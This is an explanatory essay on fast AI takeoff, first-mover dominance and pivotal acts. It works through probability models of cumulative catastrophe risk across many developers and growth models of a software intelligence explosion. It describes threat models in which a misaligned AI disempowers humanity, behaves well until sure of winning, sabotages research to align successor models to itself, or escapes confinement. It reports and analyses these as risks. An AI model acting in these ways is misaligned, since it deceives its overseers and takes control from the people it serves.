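# Fast Takeoff and First-Mover Dominance: Would One AI Developer Settle the Outcome Before Others Catch Up?

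## Why many developers over many years add up to a large risk

Fast takeoff is the hypothesis that AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months. First-mover dominance is the further claim that the first developer to make that jump will gain a lead large enough to determine the world's future before anyone else catches up. Both ideas bear on the worry that if many companies and governments remain able to build dangerous AI for years, one of them will eventually make a fatal mistake. A quick and final victory by the first developer would stop that risk from accumulating, though not necessarily to anyone's benefit.

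### Terms

*Transformative AI* is AI able to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted the term in 2016, when Karnofsky proposed it in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* as more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, a machine with roughly a person's general mental abilities).

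An AI is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what its developers intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues goals of its own that conflict with theirs. Misalignment doesn't require malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the standard argument that a capable machine can serve almost any goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, while people both use resources and interfere. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, described the resulting takeover in a November 2026 lecture. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said that AI systems with goals would "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would get about as far as one person trying to stop the US military.

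A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A *fast takeoff* lasts days to months and a *slow takeoff* lasts years or decades, though writers define the terms differently. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a fast takeoff takes months or even minutes and a slow one takes years, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. That contrast combines how quickly AI improves with how many developers share in the improvement. The two are worth separating because a very fast takeoff could in principle happen in several places at once.

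Bostrom also coined *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every move opponents could make. A world is *multipolar* when several developers or states hold AI of similar power, so that none has such an advantage.

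### The argument

The worry about many developers rests on four premises:

1. Developers will be able to build AI that could cause a catastrophe before anyone knows how to align it reliably.
2. Many developers will have this ability, and their number will grow.
3. Nobody will be able to hold all of them back.
4. Each time one of them puts such an AI to use, there is some chance that it is misaligned and that a catastrophe follows.

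Each such occasion is a *deployment draw*, like a draw from an urn that holds a few black balls. The *window* is the period in which developers can build dangerous AI but nobody yet has reliable alignment or defence. If the window stays open for long and many developers keep drawing, somebody eventually draws a black ball, because small chances add up over many tries.

Yudkowsky's essay contains the best-known statement of the second and third premises. He argues that actors with less and less of the world's computing power will become able to build dangerous AI, because the graphics chips that run it are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors refrained from building such AI, that would only postpone the deadline. Removing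 the deadline would require progress in both hardware and software to stop completely, everywhere on Earth.

The numbers deserve little weight. Yudkowsky doesn't derive them, and elsewhere in the same essay the rivals arrive after six months, a year, or "six months or three years". The argument only requires that rivals keep arriving and that they do so before anyone finds a solution.

Yudkowsky's essay pairs the time limit with a second difficulty. Researchers normally learn by failing and trying again, but he argues that a serious failure with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. Developers therefore have to get alignment right on what the essay calls the "first critical try". They can study weaker systems beforehand, but some problems may appear only once a system is strong enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks either difficulty alone would be a terrible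 challenge by historical standards, though he grants that people would probably solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

A cautious developer could build an AI too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky compares this to building a sponge, which is also very safe but does nothing to stop another laboratory from building a dangerous AI six months later.

Even if restraint only delays the deadline, that delay may be exactly what alignment research needs. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, argued in July 2026 that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They proposed putting it off to 2040. Whether that would work depends on how much faster alignment improves during the delay than dangerous ability spreads. Yudkowsky's essay gives reasons for pessimism about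 alignment, but none of them follows from the number of actors.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky compared AI developers to racers crossing a minefield. Each wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine, and a single mine can endanger all the racers. A developer close to building very powerful AI risks causing a disaster if it rushes, and risks letting a less careful developer cause one if it holds back. Two companies that both prefer to go slowly might still race because each fears that the other is reckless.

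Karnofsky gives two further reasons for concern. First, training a system not to misbehave may teach it to misbehave only when nobody can stop it, so a developer may sincerely believe that its system is safe when it isn't. Second, even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and a safe system takes only about 10% more effort than an unsafe one, Karnofsky still finds the situation nerve-wracking because so many developers could skip the extra effort.

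But Karnofsky's minefield allows for a way through that Yudkowsky's version lacks. Karnofsky hopes that at any given time the cautious actors will together have enough power to contain the incautious ones. They could share safety methods, monitor for dangerous projects, and use their own safe AI to find and patch security holes before someone else's AI exploits them. No single developer has to win, as long as the cautious ones collectively stay ahead until the window closes. That is a demanding condition, and ordinary commercial incentives won't produce it on their own.

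### The assumption about the first deployment

The argument so far assumes that later deployments still add risk after the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's sixth actor matters only if the first five have not destroyed the world, taken control of it, or made it safe. This assumption depends on what the first powerful AI does, and it can fail in two ways.

The first developer to build a powerful, aligned AI, meaning one that does what it is supposed to do, might use it for a *pivotal act*, an action that prevents anyone else from deploying a catastrophic AI. This is one way of *closing the window*, which means ending the series of deployments that each carry some risk of catastrophe.

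Alternatively, the first powerful AI might be misaligned and disempower or kill everyone in pursuit of its own goals, leaving no one able to make a second attempt.

In both cases there is one draw instead of many, so the total risk is the risk of that single draw. This is good news only if that draw is fairly safe. It may not be, because the first developer has had the least time to learn and may have hurried to be first.

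The two endings also require different degrees of power. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because domination may require being safe from future attacks as well as present ones. A misaligned AI could end the series with one catastrophe, even if it perished in the process, whereas an aligned developer would have to hold everyone else back for as long as the window would otherwise have stayed open. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a plausible "phase change" after which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes any nation racing for such an advantage, still lists as open questions how intelligent the AI would have to be and whether other countries could retaliate. So there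 may be a range of ability in which a first mover could cause a catastrophe but could not secure a lasting advantage.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the draws to go on for years. The essay argues that while "the number of actors with AGI is few or one", they must use it to stop the others, because the time limit rules out any other solution. The line about five more actors in two years describes what happens if the leader fails to act, though quoted alone it reads like a forecast.

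### One winner, or years of parity

The single-winner picture goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage quoted in a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky, Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result an *intelligence explosion*, meaning rapid progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The passage gives no timetable and doesn't mention rivals. Yudkowsky argued that the process would be fast, citing AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that overtook all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he expected the economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until, quite suddenly, everybody dies. On his view, nearly finished versions of an invention often have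 almost no effect, so an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait to strike until it could hide everything. Bostrom argued that a fast enough takeoff would probably leave one project far ahead of all the others.

The economist Robin Hanson argued against this in an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as a book. Hanson (2017), in *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now*, argues that the single-winner story requires more than machines becoming very smart, or doing so soon. A small team must find a big improvement to its AI, the improved AI must quickly help it find several more, and within hours to months this one system must be better than the rest of the world combined, including other AI teams, at either innovation or theft. Hanson thinks intelligence consists of a great many separate skills that no single change would improve together, so he considers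 the story unlikely. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, saying that someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the world. He counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubled over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In a slow takeoff, several developers could stay roughly level throughout.

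This dispute depends partly on what it means to be ahead. A developer's *time lead* is how long the second developer needs to reach the leader's present level. Its *capability lead* is how much more capable its AI is than the second developer's at the same moment. A six-month time lead might mean a slightly better product when progress is slow, but an overwhelming advantage during an intelligence explosion. Christiano accepted something close to this in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book run by Grace (2014). Christiano wrote that very fast change could well produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and estimated that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget smaller than the world's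 militaries.

Parity may change how bad each draw is, as well as the number of draws. Hanson argues that law, competition, social norms and politics already keep powerful organisations in check, and could do the same for a rogue AI surrounded by others of similar strength. If he is right, a long multipolar period brings many deployments of misaligned AI, few or none of which end the world, and the fourth premise of the argument is much weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky would reply that a misaligned AI has every reason to behave well until it is sure of winning, so the checks would never be tested before then. Hanson's comparison also seems to have a serious gap, because firms, cities and nations all depend on people to carry out their plans, and AI systems might not.

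Christiano is cited for the slow view, but his current estimate, given in the November interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. The interview treats an intelligence explosion as something to plan for. Christiano wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal the superintelligence in the middle of the explosion. Such a theft would immediately put a second developer level with the first, however large the lead had been, so this danger fits neither the slow nor the fast view neatly.

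## Probability models: how an early winner changes the total risk

The worry about having many AI developers is that small chances of catastrophe add up. Simple arithmetic can show how much of that combined risk a single early winner would remove, but the probabilities have to come from elsewhere. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, notes in a 2026 brief that there is little empirical evidence for judging the chance of an AI catastrophe, so experts often rely on their best guesses. The numbers below are therefore illustrative, and the calculations are meant to show how much the total risk changes when those numbers change.

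### Forty independent draws

Suppose each deployment draw has a probability p of ending in catastrophe. The world gets through one draw with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another, the world gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If eight developers each deploy five successive generations of AI, and each of the forty deployments carries an independent 5% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The total risk is therefore about 87%, and it passes 50% at the fourteenth deployment. The total depends heavily on the risk per deployment, falling to 64% if each carries a 2.5% chance of disaster and 33% if each carries a 1% chance.

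The same sum can be done over months instead of deployments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month gives H = 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%.

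The AI Futures Project also uses 1% a month as its example of a legal risk limit for each frontier company, with outside assessors judging the risk. Three companies that stayed at that limit would together create a 30% risk over a year and 42% over eighteen months, which is how long the Project expects a takeoff to last at full speed. Both figures are well below the 75% the Project estimates for an unregulated takeoff. Still, a monthly limit that sounds strict for one company allows a large total risk when several companies stay at it for a year or more.

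### Adding an early winner

Now let one developer get there first. Its deployment fails catastrophically with probability q. If it succeeds, the developer closes the window with probability c, and nobody makes another draw. If it succeeds but can't close the window, the other n − 1 draws go ahead as before. A catastrophe can then happen at the first draw, or at one of the later draws if the first goes well and the window stays open. The total is

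q + (1 − q)(1 − c)[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

The expression in square brackets is the risk from the remaining thirty-nine draws, which is about 86% when p is 5%. The table gives the total risk for forty draws at the same p.

| Risk of the first draw (q) | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 46% | 21% | 5% |
| 30% | 91% | 60% | 42% | 30% |

With c = 1 the total risk is just q, so in the best case an early winner cuts it from 87% to 5%. The benefit shrinks quickly when closing the window is uncertain. At c = 0.5 the total is 46%, because half of the successful first deployments leave the world facing nearly all of the original draws. The formula takes c as given, but how large c could be depends on whether a leader can stop its rivals.

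Suppose instead that the leader hurries, so that its own draw carries a 30% risk, and that it then has an 80% chance of preventing further draws. The total risk is 42%, less than half that of forty independent draws, but 30 of the 42 points come from the leader's own draw.

The formula also shows roughly how caution trades off against speed. When q is near 5% and c is near 0.8, raising q by ten percentage points increases the total risk by about eight points, and raising c by ten points lowers it by about eight. A developer that cuts corners to lengthen its lead therefore does not reduce the total risk if the shortcut adds as much to q as the longer lead adds to c.

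If the first developer to build a powerful AI settles the outcome, additional developers can add little to the total risk. A commenter on the online essay *Marginal risk is BS* gave an example with three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then, and the first to build one permanently decides the outcome. The chance of doom is 89% with three developers and 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The essay had suggested that with three to ten developers, each accounts for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. Its author accepted the correction and added that the simpler estimate is more accurate when the risks are smaller. That estimate is also more accurate when no developer can prevent the others from building their own AI, because each additional developer then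 adds another chance of catastrophe.

The formula assumes the leader closes the window either at once or never, but a real leader might need months, during which rivals would keep drawing. It leaves p unchanged if the leader fails to close the window, though the leader might lower p by sharing defences or raise it by frightening rivals into rushing. It also counts only catastrophes from misaligned AI, so a winner who closed the window and then ruled everyone else by force would count as a success in the table.

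### Fewer draws can still be dangerous draws

Racing to be first can itself raise q. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this race and puts the risk of catastrophe at 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. An extra laboratory adds no hazard by itself in the model, so the increase comes entirely from each laboratory racing harder. These percentages depend on assumptions about the prize and the danger, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

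Rivals can also affect each other's draws more directly. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines safety policies that let a company lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The rationale is that the danger already exists, so lowering safeguards to match adds little risk. GovAI points out that a company may misjudge its competitor's model, and that a single careless release could lead many companies to relax their safeguards at the same time. Under such policies p isn't constant, because one developer's bad practice raises the risk of everyone's next draw.

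The leader may also have to take the risk several times, because it is unlikely to go in one step from a system that can barely cause a catastrophe to one that can hold back the rest of the world. If it must deploy five successive models to get there, and each carries a 5% risk, then its total risk q is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With ten models it is 40%. Halving the number of developers therefore does little to reduce the total risk if those that remain go through model generations faster.

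Gan divides the danger into two parts. *Step hazard* comes from training a model more capable than any before it, which may behave in ways its developers haven't seen, so it grows with each gain in capability. *State hazard* comes from keeping a model of a given ability in use, so it grows with time. A very fast takeoff by one developer reduces state hazard by shortening the time spent at each level. The step hazard remains because the developer still has to pass through the same levels, and it has less time to learn how to control each new model. Gan's model of a single laboratory uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75% for the risk of a full-speed takeoff. If that figure were right, a winner certain to end the period of risk would still leave the total at 75%, not much better than the roughly 87% from forty independent draws at 5% each. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the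 hazard lies in the second half of the climb in capability, which a laboratory at full speed finishes in about three months.

Successive models from one developer are also linked because one model could influence how the next is trained. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier, partly to delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research and align the next model to itself. If that happened, one misaligned model would compromise all the later ones in the same line, and a series of apparently successful deployments would not be reassuring.

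### Draws that share a cause

The 87% figure requires forty separate gambles. *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk* corrects an earlier calculation, about an imaginary system named SketchyBot, that ignored this requirement. If running SketchyBot for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a 95% chance only if each month is a separate gamble. But the 5% might express ignorance about what kind of system SketchyBot is. Perhaps there is a 95% chance that it is completely safe and a 5% chance that it destroys the world as soon as someone turns it on. In that case, running it for five years is as risky as running it for one day.

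A risk can involve both chance and ignorance. CSET gives the example of a six-sided die with one face showing a star, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. If a star meant catastrophe, the chance on each roll could be anything from one in six to four in six. More rolls would not average out the ignorance about the hidden faces, because those faces are the same on every roll.

AI developers could be in a similar position. Suppose the technology they share is equally likely to be safe, with p equal to 0, or dangerous, with p equal to 10%. The average risk of a single draw is still 5%. Forty draws lead to catastrophe about 98.5% of the time if the technology is dangerous and never if it is safe, so the total risk is about 49% rather than 87%. Catastrophe is therefore much less certain than it appeared, even without an early winner.

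In this version, surviving some draws is also evidence that the technology is safe. After ten deployments without a catastrophe, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 50% to 26%, and the risk of the next draw falls from 5% to 2.6%. After twenty, that risk is about 1.1%. But this learning depends on failures being visible. A misaligned AI that behaves well until it is sure of winning would produce the same record as a safe one. The SketchyBot essay acknowledges this but still treats survival as some evidence of safety. That seems right for systems too weak to win, but much less convincing for systems nearly strong enough.

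Which model fits depends on how an AI would come to fail. If its goals are set during training, every later month and every extra copy repeats the result of one random draw. One commenter, who runs software systems professionally, compared this to deploying new code, where most of the risk comes when the code is switched on. But an AI with good goals might still go badly wrong on rare inputs. If 1% of possible questions triggered such a failure, the risk would build up with each question asked, even if the system itself were deterministic. The SketchyBot essay still gives considerable weight to a roughly constant risk for as long as a system runs, for instance because it might escape confinement or work out something dangerous about the world.

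Developers' successes and failures at alignment are probably also correlated, though it is unclear how strongly. Developers use similar methods, and because training an advanced AI costs far more than running copies of it, many organisations will buy or copy a system that already works. The first successful system's flaws would spread with it, which makes that system unusually important even in a slow takeoff. However, organisations adapt models to their own purposes with further training, which may change how well aligned they are.

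Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. Shared weaknesses increase the risk for a developer that relies on several safeguards at once. In the paper's example, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if their failures are independent, but a 10% chance if they always fail together.

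Shared weaknesses among a single developer's safeguards raise p, because the safeguards prevent disaster as long as one of them holds. For a given p, though, shared weaknesses across the forty deployments make the total risk lower than the independent formula gives, because one failure is enough for disaster. Anyone who cites correlation to argue that the total is only 49% should therefore check whether the 5% average was too low because it left out shared weaknesses among safeguards.

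One shared weakness on Dung and Mai's list is that a technique may work up to some level of ability and then stop working, especially if abilities jump suddenly. Forty safe deployments below that level would be little evidence that the first one above it would be safe. An early winner would help in this case only if it ended the period of risk while its AI was still below that level.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* guesses that the total risk lies somewhere between that of one shared gamble and that of forty separate ones. For the first AGI to cause doom, it must have goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its makers must fail to align it (25%), it must get access to real-world resources (75%), and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and together they give about 5%. Although the essay expects alignment and monitoring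 to improve with practice, and the outcomes of successive AGIs to be highly correlated, it puts the risk for the whole series at about 25%. That is roughly what five independent draws at 5% would produce, however many AGIs people build. The author made these estimates off the top of the head and thought them easy to dispute. A more pessimistic set gives about 45% for the first AGI alone.

Correlation also reduces how much an early winner lowers the total risk. If p is 0 or 10% with equal odds, a first deployer with a 50% chance of closing the window brings the total down from 49% to about 27%, a reduction of 22 points. With independent draws, the reduction is 41 points. In the correlated case, a leader so hasty that its own draw failed more than half the time would create more risk than letting all forty draws go ahead.

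### Whether a slow takeoff makes each draw safer

In the model so far, a longer period with more developers only adds draws. The case for a slow takeoff is that it also makes each draw less likely to end in disaster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this case in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. They argued that safety research done far in advance is limited because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study the actual systems, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread, perhaps matching or exceeding concern about climate change, and lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.

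They also expected a slow takeoff to produce a multipolar world, since companies would license their AIs widely and competitors would have time to catch up. They weren't sure this would be good overall, but it would keep the balance of power closer to today's while safety work continued, and it would make the world less vulnerable to a single AI turning against its makers. In the formula, a misaligned deployment is less likely to be fatal when it is surrounded by AIs of similar strength, so p falls even if misalignment is just as common. If rivals would hold a rogue AI in check, as Hanson claims, p falls for the same reason.

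Forty independent draws would match the hurried winner's 42% total risk if p, the risk per draw, fell from 5% to about 1.4%. To match the winner who is both careful and certain to close the window, p would have to fall to about 0.13%, a nearly fortyfold reduction. Hundreds of times as much research could plausibly bring p down to 1.4%, but nobody knows how quickly the risk falls as research increases.

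The timing of the research matters at least as much. If eight developers each deploy their first dangerous generation at 5% risk, the total risk is already 34%. After five generations, it reaches 55% if p halves each time, but stays at 34% if every later generation is perfectly safe. The extra effort that Cotton-Barratt and Ord hope for therefore has to come before the dangerous systems do. That is more likely if Christiano is right that weaker AI will transform the world first, and much less likely if the last step is sudden.

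*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs a later version of the case, which Sam Altman had put forward as OpenAI's strategy. Developers would use each generation of AI to help align the next, which works best when the steps between generations are small. The essay concedes that a slow takeoff probably means more actors (a larger n) and wider proliferation. It therefore recommends starting early, while only a few companies lead the field and can still coordinate. One reader replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. The speed depends mostly on the technology, the reader argued, so companies could develop advanced AI sooner and still get a fast takeoff.

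The opposing case is that aligned AI has a harder task in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the first aligned AI faces only human opponents and needs just enough capability to stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. In a slow one, misaligned AIs of similar ability are already in use, and aligned AIs have to compete with them while staying safe. Safety may reduce performance, which Dung and Mai call a *safety tax*, and developers who refuse to accept that loss get ahead.

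A common reply is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources and aligned AIs could do too. If so, aligned AIs that start with most of the world's resources should keep most of them. The philosopher Carlsmith doubts that this always holds, even if people solve alignment. Values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose to "locust-like" values that pursue growth and power for their own sake, because resources used for beauty can't be used for growth. Misaligned or merely ruthless systems would then gain a larger share of the world year after year without any single deployment being the catastrophe, so a formula that adds up separate disasters would not count the loss.

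Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people who can influence the speed of takeoff should generally push for a slow one. But they thought technical safety research today should mostly prepare for a fast one, because far less safety work would happen in that case and each additional piece would matter more. They added that publicising the power of self-improving AI could backfire by encouraging people to build it. Someone who accepts the opposing case can reject the call for a slow takeoff and still accept the research advice, since early research lowers the risk of the first draw, whoever makes it.

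## Growth models and forecasts of how fast takeoff would be

An early winner can reduce the total risk only if its AI pulls far ahead before rivals deploy dangerous AI of their own. That depends partly on how long AI takes to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. People estimate this with growth models borrowed from economics and with expert judgement. Most of the models' inputs are also judgements, so the two methods are not fully independent.

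### The feedback loop

AI companies make progress partly by using more computing power, or *compute*, and partly by improving software, which here covers algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Chip factories take years to build, so an explosion that needed no new hardware could go much faster than one that did. The loop works like this:

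1. A company builds AI that can do the work of its researchers.
2. The company runs a great many copies, which together do far more research than its human staff ever did.
3. The copies find better software, so the same chips can run more copies or more capable ones.
4. This stronger workforce finds further improvements, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The loop accelerates progress only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last.

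Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a number called r to describe whether software progress speeds up or slows down. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Software counts as doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, the extra workers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, the next doubling takes longer, and if r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

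Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The second parameter, p, measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research at any given moment. Davidson and Houlden's median value is 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by only about 23%, because the researchers duplicate some work and compete for the same chips.

Suppose the first doubling of software takes one month, close to the pace Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply just after AI takes over the research. Ten doublings would improve software about a thousandfold, roughly as much progress as the field has recently made in three years from software and compute together.

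| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% longer | 30 months |
| 0.9 | 2% longer | 11 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8.6 months |
| 2 | 10% shorter | 6.5 months |

If r is 2, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings in just over ten months, so it must stop applying at some point. Values of r near 1, such as 0.9 and 1.2, lead to very different long-run outcomes but imply similar times for the first thousandfold improvement. During that first thousandfold improvement, the initial speed of progress matters more than whether progress is accelerating.

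### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with thirty equally able AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They hold compute constant from then on and assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess the legal risk. They also assume that r falls as software improves and reaches zero at some ultimate limit. They treat three inputs as especially uncertain.

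| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r, the returns to research effort | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | 11 years |

The evidence behind these ranges is uneven. For the first input, surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose lower numbers, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements. For r, they started from a study of image-recognition software by the research group Epoch AI, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They lowered that figure to 1.2.

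The third input has the weakest support, and Davidson and Houlden call it a massive uncertainty. A person seems to learn over a lifetime using about a ten-thousandth of the computation that Davidson and Houlden assume for training the first fully automated researcher, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do. By comparison, the largest measured gain in training efficiency that Epoch reports is a hundredfold over three years.

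The simulation ran many times, with values drawn at random from the ranges. At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in about 60% of runs, and into four months in about 40%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, and the first version of ChatGPT. At least ten years of progress fit into one year in about 20% of runs, and into four months in about 10%.

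How much of this counts as a fast takeoff depends on where the takeoff ends. Davidson and Houlden guess that it would take about six years of progress from their starting point to reach an AI researcher far better than any human, and that it might take ten to reach superintelligence in every field. On those guesses, the chance of reaching superintelligence in every field is about one in ten within a few months and about one in five within a year. They estimate that their simulation also gives a one-in-five chance of a takeoff faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario of April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in about a year.

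The result depends heavily on the chosen ranges. The chance that progress accelerates, which Davidson and Houlden also put at about 60%, is the share of their range for r that lies above 1. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. Centring an equally wide range on 0.9 instead of 1.2 would lower that chance to about 45%, and the available data aren't good enough to distinguish between those two values.

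The simulation also leaves out the possibilities that would most affect the extreme outcomes, that AI discovers an entirely new approach or that the present approach stops working soon after the start. Davidson and Houlden did check two factors that could have slowed progress, the time needed to retrain models and a gradual build-up to full automation, and their broad conclusion held in both cases.

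### Whether compute limits the loop

An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until somebody tests it, and testing usually means training models on expensive chips. If 900 times as many researchers share the same chips, most may end up waiting for results. Economists would call labour and compute *complements*, meaning that more of one does little good without more of the other.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation already allows for this to some extent, because it assumes that labour and compute contribute equally to research. A 900-fold rise in labour therefore increases the research input only thirtyfold. After allowing for duplicated work, progress is about 7.7 times as fast, close to their median for the initial speed-up. If compute didn't matter, their median r would be 2.4 instead of 1.2.

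But Davidson and Houlden's formula also lets labour substitute for compute without limit, so a billion researchers would always get more done than a million, however few chips they had. Suppose instead that half the time in a research project goes to running experiments and half to thinking. Infinitely fast thinkers would then only double the project's speed, far short of eight times. Davidson and Houlden describe the assumption of unlimited substitution as important, and the simulation may depend on it more than on any other.

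Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long been sceptical for related reasons. Davidson and Houlden report that in 2025 he and Barnett doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten, or about a year of progress at recent rates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes the disputed claim as the idea that AI systems could learn to use a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data so much better that the loop would run for many factors of ten before it stopped. He doesn't rule this out, but says the evidence is too thin for high confidence.

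The main reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) centres its forecast on this ability, *research taste*, which means choosing promising directions, picking the right experiments and learning the most from each result. A company with better taste gets more out of the same chips. Improvements in taste alone could drive an intelligence explosion, provided that AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

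In the Project's median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research would take about 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. The feedback loop was considerably stronger in the Project's earlier model for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

Eli Lifland, one of the Project's forecasters, also replies that companies with huge amounts of AI labour could move into research that needs less compute, and that compute wouldn't stay constant, because AI could speed up chip design and production as well as the growth of the economy that pays for chips. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. The larger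 adjustment at three years makes sense, because new factories and robots take time to have an effect. The compute objection is therefore a much better reason to doubt a takeoff lasting weeks or a few months than one lasting two or three years.

### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano's 2018 test measures takeoff by economic output instead of software progress. It counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, faster than any large economy has ever sustained.

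A takeoff that is slow by this test might not feel slow. If world output doubled in eight years, then in four, two and one, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, although only seven years would pass between the start of the four-year doubling and the end of the one-year doubling.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, companies will have used a mediocre one to make the easy gains. Companies also compete fiercely for such gains, so one small group is unlikely to find a large, easy improvement that everyone else has missed.

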